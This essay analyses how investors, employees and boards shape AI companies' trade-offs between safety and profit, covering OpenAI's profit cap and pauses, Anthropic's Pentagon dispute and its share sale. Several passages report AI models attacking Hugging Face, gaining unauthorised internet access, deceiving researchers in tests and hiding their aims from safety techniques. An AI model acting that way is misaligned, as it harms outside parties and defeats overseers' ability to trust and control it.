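Employees who leave a frontier AI company are harder to replace than investors who sell their shares, so employees' threat to leave can succeed where an investor's threat to sell would fail. No company charter can stop employees from making that threat.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* bases its argument on this weakness. AI companies are unusually dependent on scarce engineers and on computing power from a few large technology companies, and both groups have a stake in future profits. The chapter calls these engineers and technology companies "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push OpenAI and Anthropic towards maximum profit even when shareholders can't.

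An employee can lose far more from a delay than an investor with a diversified portfolio. Suppose an engineer at a $1 trillion company holds $5 million of its shares, which is most of what she owns. A 90-day delay would cost her about $115,000 in the mildest case and about $455,000 in the most expensive. A saver with the same total wealth in an index fund that kept 2 percent of its money in the company would lose about $2,300 in the mildest case. The engineer is also one of the few people whose resignation would noticeably affect the company.

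The November 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff is good evidence that employees can overrule a board, but weaker evidence that they did it for money. The staff had a financial motive, since Altman's dismissal threatened their share sale. But they may also have liked Altman, distrusted a board that barely explained itself, or signed because everyone around them was signing. Microsoft had also offered them jobs, so they had less to lose by carrying out their threat to quit.

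Employees can also push towards caution. Google's staff protested against the company's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Amodei has said that engineers chose Anthropic because of its safety practices. A company that recruited such people might lose them if it became reckless. But the most cautious employees may leave first, as some did at OpenAI after 2023. Those who remain would be more likely to oppose further delays, and the company could shift towards profit without a shareholder vote.

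Anthropic has now given its employees a formal role in overruling the trust. If the chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* is right about what employees want, this weakens the trust. Employees can't overrule it without the founders' consent, which offers some protection. Anthropic's stock market listing may also reduce employees' financial motive over time, because employees who can sell their shares don't have to keep all their wealth in the company.

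### How much do two failures prove?

Fried and Reiter concede that their evidence includes only two failures and that guardians might work well elsewhere. So few cases allow only a rough estimate of how often guardians fail. Guardians served at Ben & Jerry's for about 21 years before the boycott, and they have served at OpenAI for nearly 8 years and at Anthropic for about 3. That makes two breakdowns in roughly 32 company-years, or one every 16 years. If breakdowns happen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one every 130 years to one every 4 or 5 years.

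The two cases also have little in common. We can learn almost nothing about how well someone would judge a dangerous AI model from an ice cream company's position on Israel. OpenAI's directors may have failed because they handled the dismissal badly. They gave Microsoft no time to prepare, published almost no evidence for their accusation and had no plan for keeping the staff. A better-prepared board with the same powers might have kept enough employees to survive.

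Fried and Reiter's claim that the guardians did "too much" depends on what would have happened without them. Zinger would probably have kept selling ice cream throughout Israel if Ben & Jerry's had never had independent directors, and Altman would probably have stayed in charge of OpenAI if it had never had a nonprofit board. In both cases the company ended up roughly where it would have been without guardians, after an expensive fight. This supports the older criticism, that guardians are too weak, at least as well as the new one. The guardians had the legal power to act but not the money, staff or allies to make their decisions last.

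Investors kept buying, and less than a year after the crisis they valued OpenAI at $157 billion, nearly twice the earlier figure. They may not have minded the risk that the board would put humanity first, or they may have learned that the board would lose if it tried. If the second explanation is right, investors have accepted the board's formal power because they expect it to reduce their returns very little.

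Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They also apply the replacement argument to guardians, and doubt that guardians at only one or two companies would help the public much. In May 2026 they thought that Anthropic had avoided a breakdown perhaps because investors could end its trust, which made the trustees less likely to go too far but also less able to protect the public. The share sale has since changed who holds that power, so Anthropic's record before the sale is a poor guide to how the new arrangement will work. Even a long period without open conflict may not last, as at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors and the owner went to court after twenty quiet years.

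## What have AI companies given up so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will put their missions ahead of profit if the two conflict. OpenAI capped its investors' returns but later dropped the cap. It has also paused training and held back a model weeks before its planned release. Anthropic has lost a military contract and delayed models. Some of these decisions cost the owners money, but each could also be explained by self-interest.

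### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). An investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million (Fortune, 2024). Investors and employees also signed agreements that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI said that it might merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, and that its investors might then get nothing.

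A cap of 100 times their investment can matter to venture investors because they make most of their money from rare, enormous successes. Suppose an investor saw a 1 percent chance that OpenAI would pay back 300 times her money and a 10 percent chance that it would pay back 50 times, and otherwise expected nothing. Each dollar would return $8 on average without the cap and $6 with it, so she would give up a quarter of the expected value even though the cap had only a 1 percent chance of applying.

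The cap on investors' returns changed who would receive OpenAI's profits and didn't by itself make the company more careful. It could still make some investors favour caution. An investor who had reached her cap would gain nothing from further growth and could lose what she had, but one far below her cap would want growth as much as any other shareholder.

OpenAI's first investors under its profit cap included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI called its investors "mission-aligned", so they resembled impact investors who accept lower returns, who are scarce. The cap also served OpenAI's own interests, because it let the company raise money without losing the goodwill of researchers who had joined a nonprofit.

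Later caps were much tighter. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated them with each investor, and Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". With a cap of five times the investment, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $300 billion would stop gaining once OpenAI was worth $1.5 trillion.

In 2025, OpenAI was seeking up to $40 billion at that $300 billion valuation, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank supplied three quarters of the first $10 billion (Fortune, 2025). SoftBank reserved the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Altman said OpenAI was dropping the cap because it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a field with many strong competitors.

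In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for about 26 percent of the shares. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value. If OpenAI ended up worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new terms would be better for it only if OpenAI was worth less than about $1.35 trillion. In 2019 OpenAI had predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff. If that was still true, the nonprofit gave up far more than it received.

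A few friendly investors had accepted a cap on their returns, but OpenAI could not keep the cap once it needed tens of billions of dollars from people who wanted an ordinary return.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed in February 2026. The department ended the contract, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, and President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

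The department also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported the formal notice on March 5. Anthropic said that the government had historically reserved this label for adversaries of the United States, and that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The company went to court.

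The contract itself was a small loss. Even if Anthropic had earned all $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4 percent of its annualized revenue of about $14 billion. If it had all been profit, it would have equaled 0.05 percent of the company's $380 billion valuation.

The retaliation was a much bigger danger than losing the contract. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that defence contractors began dropping Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the label applied only to using Claude directly on the department's contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. But Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to go much further. If the government had forbidden its contractors to deal with Anthropic at all, Amazon and Google might have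 had to choose between the Pentagon and a company that rents computers from them. Even a 5 percent chance of losing a fifth of Anthropic's value would have carried an expected cost of $3.8 billion, or 19 times the contract's value.

The legal dispute is unresolved. A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reported. Anthropic's prospectus warned that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

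All of Anthropic's owners bore this risk, and new investors chose to share it in late May, when they invested $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, two and a half times the February figure. Particle News reported that annualized revenue had meanwhile risen to $47 billion.

Anthropic's valuation rose between February and May because its revenue grew so much, even though investors went from paying about 27 times annualized revenue to about 21 times. The valuation might have risen more without the dispute, so the increase doesn't show that refusing was profitable. The lower multiple doesn't measure the cost of the dispute, because investors also pay a lower multiple when they expect growth to slow.

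Anthropic had selfish reasons to refuse. On February 28, the day after the dispute became public, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, according to Booth. Axios reported that defence officials suspected Amodei of trying to impress his own employees and engineers at rival companies. The newsletter writer mhdempsey notes in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. That support is worth a lot of money to a company that depends on scarce engineers.

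But nobody could have known in February that the government would do so little damage, and an owner who cared only about money would probably have signed. Anthropic also kept refusing after the government announced the punishment. The refusal is therefore the best evidence so far that a frontier AI company will risk a serious loss on principle. The public gained less than Anthropic risked, because OpenAI took the contract. Mhdempsey thought it was unclear whether OpenAI's deal kept the same limits.

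### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic offered Claude to customers in March 2023, when it was no longer far ahead of what the public could already use.

The delay may have kept Anthropic from leading the consumer chatbot market. But hardly anyone foresaw ChatGPT's success, not even OpenAI, which presented it as a research preview, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less. Anthropic was also small and might have struggled to serve millions of users. Any loss fell on its early backers, many of whom had invested because they shared its worries about AI. The delay slowed the AI race by a few months at most.

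In April 2026 Anthropic offered a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic was short of computing power that spring, so it could use the same machines to serve paying customers of its other models. Turning away customers therefore cost it much less revenue than it would have cost a company with idle machines.

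Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The spokesperson added that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

On the day of the share sale, Amodei compared AI development to a car that had been going 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He suggested driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build the model properly, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If that describes Anthropic accurately, the company is giving up most of a possible increase in speed. But 90 is still 50% faster than before, so shareholders who compare it with last year's speed would see no sacrifice.

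### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, could plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets. OpenAI's safety rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was responding partly to an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays".

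In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains such models without a live internet connection.

The formula used for the 90-day delay gives an upper limit on the cost of the lost time. If all of a $1 trillion company's profits arrived 26 days late, its value would fall by about $7 billion, or 0.7 percent. The true cost was probably much lower, because OpenAI kept selling its existing products during both pauses. Losing customers to a rival would have added to the cost.

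The new monitoring may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If a company spent $10 billion a year on computing that it had to monitor, monitoring would add $2 billion a year. If that expense never changed, its present value at a required return of 10 percent would be $20 billion. A monitoring rule is also easier to abandon than a pause, because a company can't recover the time a pause has already taken.

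On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called it a cancellation. Gangwar reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that the model had tried to deceive researchers in tests.

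OpenAI's investors had few ways to show approval or anger, because they had no vote on any of this and the company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange.

An owner who cared only about money might have made the same decisions. A company whose software attacks other businesses risks lawsuits and new regulation. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or opens apps without permission, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected OpenAI's brand, much as the recall helped save Tylenol's. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible was especially useful.

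### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to give up more profit for safety than they have so far. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

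People inside both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Shareholders would lose less than the value of the lost sales, because a company can use its best model to write code and design the next one. A company could give up a year of sales and end up further ahead of its rivals, in which case withholding the model would be partly an investment.

Withholding a model from release might not make the public much safer. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI had not released. Ending training would reduce that danger more, but it would cost owners far more, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done it.

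### The case that profit will win

In April 2026 the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong argued that AI companies will behave like any other company and maximise shareholders' returns as far as the law allows. According to Delfineo's *AI companies are just companies* (2026), a summary of the column, Armstrong believes that Amodei is sincere about safety but that his sincerity matters little compared with the incentives. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in a single round, from investors who expected high returns and knew that the company would need more money for computing.

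Investors can't simply replace a cautious chief executive at OpenAI or Anthropic, because they don't control either board. Armstrong's argument is stronger when it rests on the need for capital, since a board that no investor elected still has to persuade investors to buy new shares. OpenAI's profit cap is a good example. Anthropic is less exposed to this pressure for now because it has a large cash reserve.

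Mhdempsey makes a similar argument about customers. In this account, the companies that moved fastest won the market, users rebelled against preachy models, and safety teams came to look like an expense that slowed releases. Mhdempsey cites Anthropic as an example because it removed a firm promise to pause from its safety policy. Such a promise costs shareholders almost nothing while the danger is distant, and they never bear the larger cost if the company drops the promise as the danger approaches.

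Other critics dismiss the warnings as doom marketing, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful. Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against this view, at least as it applies to investors. If talk of catastrophe helped to sell shares, Anthropic would probably have emphasised it there, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing the danger down. The warnings that did appear are weak evidence of sincerity, because securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose serious risks.

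Some people who share the fears behind these warnings still object to Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale.

### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's answer to the sceptics is that a careful AI developer can also prosper. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to prove this and to get its rivals competing on safety.

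Many safety precautions plausibly help an AI company win customers. A bank that lets Claude into its computer systems wants a model that follows instructions, keeps data confidential and doesn't delete files, and it may pay more for one. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and its revenue more than tripled in the months after the government blacklisted it. But Booth reported in early March that Claude Code, a tool for programmers, was already one of Anthropic's fastest-growing products, and customers may have bought it because it wrote good code.

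The bank has much less reason to pay for precautions that protect other people. If Anthropic spends $1 billion to stop criminals from using Claude to design a virus, the bank gets almost none of the benefit, and it may be annoyed when the model refuses an innocent question about biology. So customers will mainly pay for safety that protects themselves. The most important precautions protect everyone else, and the owners would still have to give up profit to fund those.

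Both sceptics suggest ways to narrow this gap. Armstrong wants the law to make investors bear more of the cost when AI does harm. Mhdempsey wants to build safety into product certification, service contracts and liability, so that careful companies earn more than careless ones. If these measures worked, shareholders would have less need to accept lower valuations for the sake of safety.

### What each view predicts

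Most of the AI companies' decisions so far are consistent with every view, because they cost little money or had a good business reason. The views differ more about precautions that mainly protect outsiders, especially when a rival doesn't take them.

| Type of precaution | If profit comes first | If safety sells | If the company accepts real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects customers | Adopts it if it pays | Adopts it and gains customers | Adopts it |
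| Protects outsiders at a small cost | Adopts it for publicity or legal reasons | Adopts it if customers admire it | Adopts it |
| Protects outsiders at a large cost while a rival goes ahead | Drops or redefines it | Drops it unless customers reward it | Keeps it |

OpenAI's pauses fit the top two rows. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes closest to the bottom row, since the company risked a large loss and a rival took the contract. But the loss was small relative to Anthropic's growth, so the case doesn't show how long the company would hold out under a severe penalty.

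The powerful models that Mills described could provide a harder test. Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic had a model that was profitable and safe for its buyers but dangerous to everyone else. Armstrong's view would be hard to defend if the company kept the model off the market for a year, and didn't use it to speed up its own research, while a competitor sold an equally powerful one. His case would be much stronger if the company released the model soon after a competitor released one, over the objections of its safety staff.

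## What do share prices and shareholder votes show about AI safety?

Shareholders of listed companies can vote and can sell their shares on an exchange, unlike OpenAI's investors when it paused its training runs. In September 2026 they had to judge how an AI slowdown would affect profits, and in November they could buy publicly traded Anthropic shares for the first time. They have also voted on proposals about AI at annual meetings.

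### What an event study can measure

Event studies, such as those of the Tylenol poisonings and the Hershey sale, start from several months of past prices, which show how closely a share normally follows the market. On the day of the news, the part of the share's return that the market can't explain is

*abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)*

where *R* is the share's return that day, *M* is the market's return, *β* is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and *α* is its average return when the market stays flat.

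Suppose a chipmaker has a *β* of 1.5 and an *α* of zero. If the market falls 0.5 percent, the chipmaker's shares should fall 0.75 percent. If they fall 3.4 percent instead, the abnormal return is about −2.7 percent. But chip shares are volatile. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on ordinary days, abnormal returns at least that large, positive or negative, occur on more than a quarter of those days.

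The least expensive version of the 90-day delay considered earlier, which cost a company 2.3 percent of its value, would be just as hard to detect in one company's share price. The most expensive version, which cost 9.1 percent, would stand out if investors hadn't expected it and no other news moved the price that day.

An event study also can't show whether investors approve of a decision, because a share price depends on both the profits they expect and the return they require.

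### The Monday after the call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. Investors in New York could first respond on Monday. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that chipmakers were falling that morning but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were rising. By the close, the overall market had recovered some of its losses, while several chipmakers had fallen further.

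| | Monday morning | Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down more than 3 percent | Down 3.4 percent |
| Marvell, another chip company | Down 5 to 6 percent | Down at least 7.1 percent |
| Nasdaq Composite index | Down 1.3 percent at one point | Down 0.6 percent |
| Alphabet and Meta | Up almost 2 percent and about 1.4 percent | Their sector, communication services, up 2.8 percent |

*AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) gives the closing figures for Nvidia and the Nasdaq, and a report in the German magazine BÖRSE ONLINE gives Marvell's. The sector's gain comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Alphabet and Meta probably kept their morning gains, since they are by far the largest companies in that sector. Microsoft was up 1.6 percent in the morning, but its sector, technology, closed 1.7 percent lower.

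### Why did Alphabet rise while Nvidia fell?

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown in AI progress would hurt the companies that sell equipment for data centres much more than the ones that buy it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building and "just digest what they have", and their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with far more cash.

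The amounts are plausible. A 2 percent rise adds $88 billion to the value of a company the size of Alphabet, which was worth about $4.4 trillion in June. A company that spent $200 billion a year on data centres could save that much by cutting that spending by a fifth for a little over two years, if its revenue held up.

Investors had already shown they disliked the spending. In July, Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent after it reported higher AI costs, although its revenue had grown 24 percent in a year (Nordqvist, 2026, *Alphabet and Tesla AI spending worries shake tech stocks*). But Luria's explanation doesn't fit Amazon, which spends as heavily as the others and was down about 1.6 percent on the morning of September 14.

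Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending would fall at all. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he expected Meta, software companies and other developers to use the time to catch up. This would explain why Adobe rose 5.3 percent and Autodesk 7.8 percent. Choe noted that shares in several software companies had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI would undercut them. On this view, investors were betting that a company's restraint mostly helps its competitors, which is the replacement argument.

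Cybersecurity companies made the largest gains. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose between 12 and 14 percent, according to BÖRSE ONLINE. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Investors who bought these shares may have believed his warning without expecting anyone to slow down.

Luria didn't think a slowdown had begun, because no company had announced that it would stop training models. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS didn't expect a drastic slowdown either, but he called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, whose share prices already depended on a very favourable outlook. Small doubts can matter a lot at such prices. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third, and investors came to think one was 10 percentage points more likely, the share price would drop by about 3.3 percent, which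 is almost exactly how much it fell.

None of these explanations requires investors to care about safety. If Luria is right, a joint slowdown might not be a sacrifice for shareholders of Alphabet and Meta, because it would let both companies stop an expensive race. Nvidia's shareholders, who had no say in the matter, were the most likely to lose money.

Share prices that day are also a crude test of the argument about diversified owners. If investors had believed that a slowdown was coming and would save other companies more than it cost the AI industry, the whole market should have risen. Instead, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.5 percent. The same fall across a $60 trillion stock market would be about $300 billion. But investors had other reasons to sell that day, and few seem to have believed in the slowdown.

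### Oil, interest rates and the week that followed

Fighting in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, and an attack had disabled an important Saudi pipeline. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel on Monday morning before settling at $105.68, up 1 percent. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time in almost three years. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88 percent, according to Xinhua.

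Higher bond yields lower share prices because investors then demand a higher return on shares too. The effect is greatest for companies whose profits lie far in the future, as they do for much of the AI industry. But the ten-year yield closed at 4.98 percent, up from 4.96 percent on Friday. Raising the required return from 10 to 10.02 percent would lower the valuation of a company with steady profits by only 0.2 percent. Bond yields could therefore explain more of the morning's losses than of the full day's.

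Neither oil nor bonds can easily explain why Marvell fell while Alphabet rose, so the gap between companies is better evidence about the slowdown than the fall in the whole market. SoftBank's 10.7 percent fall in Tokyo is harder to interpret. It came after Altman supported a slowdown, but he had also said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which delayed the day when SoftBank could turn its OpenAI stake into cash.

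A week later the losses had disappeared. The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,122 on September 21, about 3 percent above its level before Amodei's essay, and Intel gained 12.2 percent in one day (The Straits Times, *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat*, 2026). Investors may have decided that nobody was going to slow down. But oil prices and bond yields had also fallen, so the recovery is as hard to interpret as the drop.

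### What Anthropic told its buyers

OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in September. Anthropic sold shares in November, which gave investors their first chance to set a public price on a company that says it will weigh safety against profit.

Investors had plenty of warning. Anthropic's prospectus devoted 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, by Mills's count. It said that AI systems might act harmfully on a large scale without anyone telling them to. It also said that Anthropic's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims. The company's ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

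The business professor Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus treats each danger as a possible cost to Anthropic. For example, the prospectus warns that people might use the company's own statements about AI risk against it in court. Chakravorti wanted a second document with figures for the harm to everyone else, since Anthropic's legal form obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against the public's. An investor willing to give up money for safety would need those figures, because the voting rule depends on how much harm a precaution prevents.

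Before seeing Anthropic's prospectus, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored the company's governance at 8.0 but said the score could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5. No other score on its list had such a wide range. PitchBook was unsure who would control the company, including whether the founders would get extra votes and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status.

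### The price

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The company first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83, which raised $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). It raised more than SpaceX did in its own offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

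The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so it includes shares Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees. Each founder's 240 million shares make up about 2 percent of the existing shares, so at $83 each the existing shares alone were worth about $1 trillion.

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price and sell 19 percent more shares than planned. The total came to nearly $120 billion, according to Zinner, including the $26 billion private sale to technology companies and the extra shares the banks could sell.

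Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). The next day, a Friday, they fell 8.5 percent to $88.91 (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). But the Nasdaq also fell 5.3 percent that day, and Nvidia fell 14 percent.

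We can't use an event study to measure how much of Anthropic's fall on the second day was specific to the company, because estimating *β* takes months of past prices and Anthropic had only one afternoon of them. If its *β* was 1.6, the fall in the Nasdaq explains all of Anthropic's fall. If it was 1, Anthropic fell 3.2 percentage points more than expected.

Some professional investors stayed away. Will Hobbs of the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was too high, and mentioned doubts about the market's size and Anthropic's ability to fend off competitors. The fund manager Ken Fisher said investors can often buy a newly listed company more cheaply later. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked three of the banks handling the sale to postpone it. According to SOC's *Artificial Intelligence*, its criticisms concerned Anthropic's operations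 and governance. It also complained that technology executives were using special voting shares and compliant boards to escape accountability to investors.

### Is there a discount for safety?

If investors expected Anthropic to give up profit for safety, they should have paid less for its shares. One sign of such a discount would be a lower price relative to revenue. At the offer price, buyers paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, slightly more than the 21 times investors paid in May. Growth had slowed since then, which should have lowered the multiple. There is therefore no visible safety discount, but rising optimism about something else, such as Anthropic's profit margins, could have hidden one.

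Two larger changes make it almost impossible to isolate the effect of a safety decision on Anthropic's valuation. The first is slower growth. In October, the valuation investors reportedly had in mind fell by 25 percent, to $1.5 trillion. But prediction markets lowered Anthropic's valuation by only about 4 percent on the news of its third-quarter revenue, according to Mowshowitz, who thought traders already knew about its difficulties. The gap between these two estimates of the loss from bad news about growth is far larger than the cost of the most expensive 90-day delay.

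The other is the fall in technology shares. Between October 6 and November 20, the Nasdaq lost 17.9 percent and Nvidia lost 47.5 percent. Bomey's explanations include doubts about AI spending, tighter credit, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and votes against new data centres in the midterm elections. Anthropic's shares lost 13 percent between their first trade and that day's close.

The best comparison would be with an otherwise identical company that had made no promises about safety, but none exists. OpenAI is private and controlled by its own foundation, and SpaceX also has a rocket business.

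The lack of a visible discount doesn't show that investors are willing to pay for safety. They may not have expected to pay for it, since Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone.

Anthropic's price also doesn't show that investors dismissed the warnings about catastrophe. Suppose they saw a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would wipe out Anthropic but leave other companies unharmed. They would require a return about one point higher, say 11 percent instead of 10, which would cut the value of a company with steady profits by about 9 percent. But a 1 percent chance of human extinction threatens every investment equally. Investors couldn't avoid it by moving their money into a supermarket chain, so even those who feared it would have no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic in particular.

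### What shareholders have voted on

Votes should be easier to interpret than prices because each proposal makes a specific request. In 2024, shareholders asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the dangers of AI-generated misinformation, and each proposal won roughly a sixth of all votes. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI won about a tenth of the votes that year. In December, more than a third of the votes at Microsoft supported a report on how the company obtains its training data.

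The results for Alphabet and Meta understate the support among ordinary shareholders, because their founders hold most of the votes. If insiders have a fraction *f* of the votes and all vote against, a proposal that wins a fraction *t* of the total has the support of

*t / (1 − f)*

of everyone else. With a sixth of the total, this comes to about 34 percent of outside votes at Alphabet and 43 percent at Meta. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling owner, so their figures need little or no adjustment. Support from outside owners therefore seems to have been much more similar at Meta and Microsoft than the raw results suggest.

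In the best-known proposal of 2026, more than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management asked Alphabet to report on how gaps in its oversight could let customers such as governments use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting people. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, supported the proposal although Alphabet's management opposed it, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

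The supporters didn't expect to win the June vote against Alphabet's founders. Their coalition held about $2.2 billion of shares, or 0.05 percent of the company. They hoped the pressure would make Alphabet review its practices.

They also argued that the report would be good for shareholders. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim investment firm in the coalition, pointed out that many students had pledged not to work for Alphabet, which could make it harder to hire the people who would "help grow the value of the investment". Fund managers owe their clients a return, so they have a reason to make a financial argument even if their real concern is human rights.

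Even if the report had led Alphabet to give up Project Nimbus, the cost would have been small. The whole contract was worth about 1 percent of Alphabet's quarterly revenue. The coalition's share of the loss would have been at most $600,000, on a holding of $2.2 billion.

### Asking for a better return

SOC Investment Group has filed proposals with a different aim for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It asks each company to disclose what it earns on its AI spending. It also asks Amazon how much revenue it would need for its AI investments to earn what the company has earned over the past ten years.

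Amazon's yearly capital spending rose from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026, according to the proposal by SOC Investment Group. Over the past twelve months, it spent $42 billion more than its business brought in. In October its shares fell 7 percent after its spending exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion. SOC argues that shareholders are "flying blind" without better figures.

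SOC Investment Group also mentions on its website that AI may pose existential risks, but these proposals are about money. They could still slow AI down. If the reports showed that data centres were losing money, shareholders might demand that companies build fewer of them, and developers would have less computing power to train new models. But managers under pressure to show a return could also release products sooner and test them less.

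None of these proposals, from 2024 to those filed for 2027, called for shareholders to accept a loss. Most called for a report, which costs a large company almost nothing. Shareholders could vote for one because they wanted to protect the public or because they were worried only about lawsuits. Those who voted against might care about safety but think the company already published enough.

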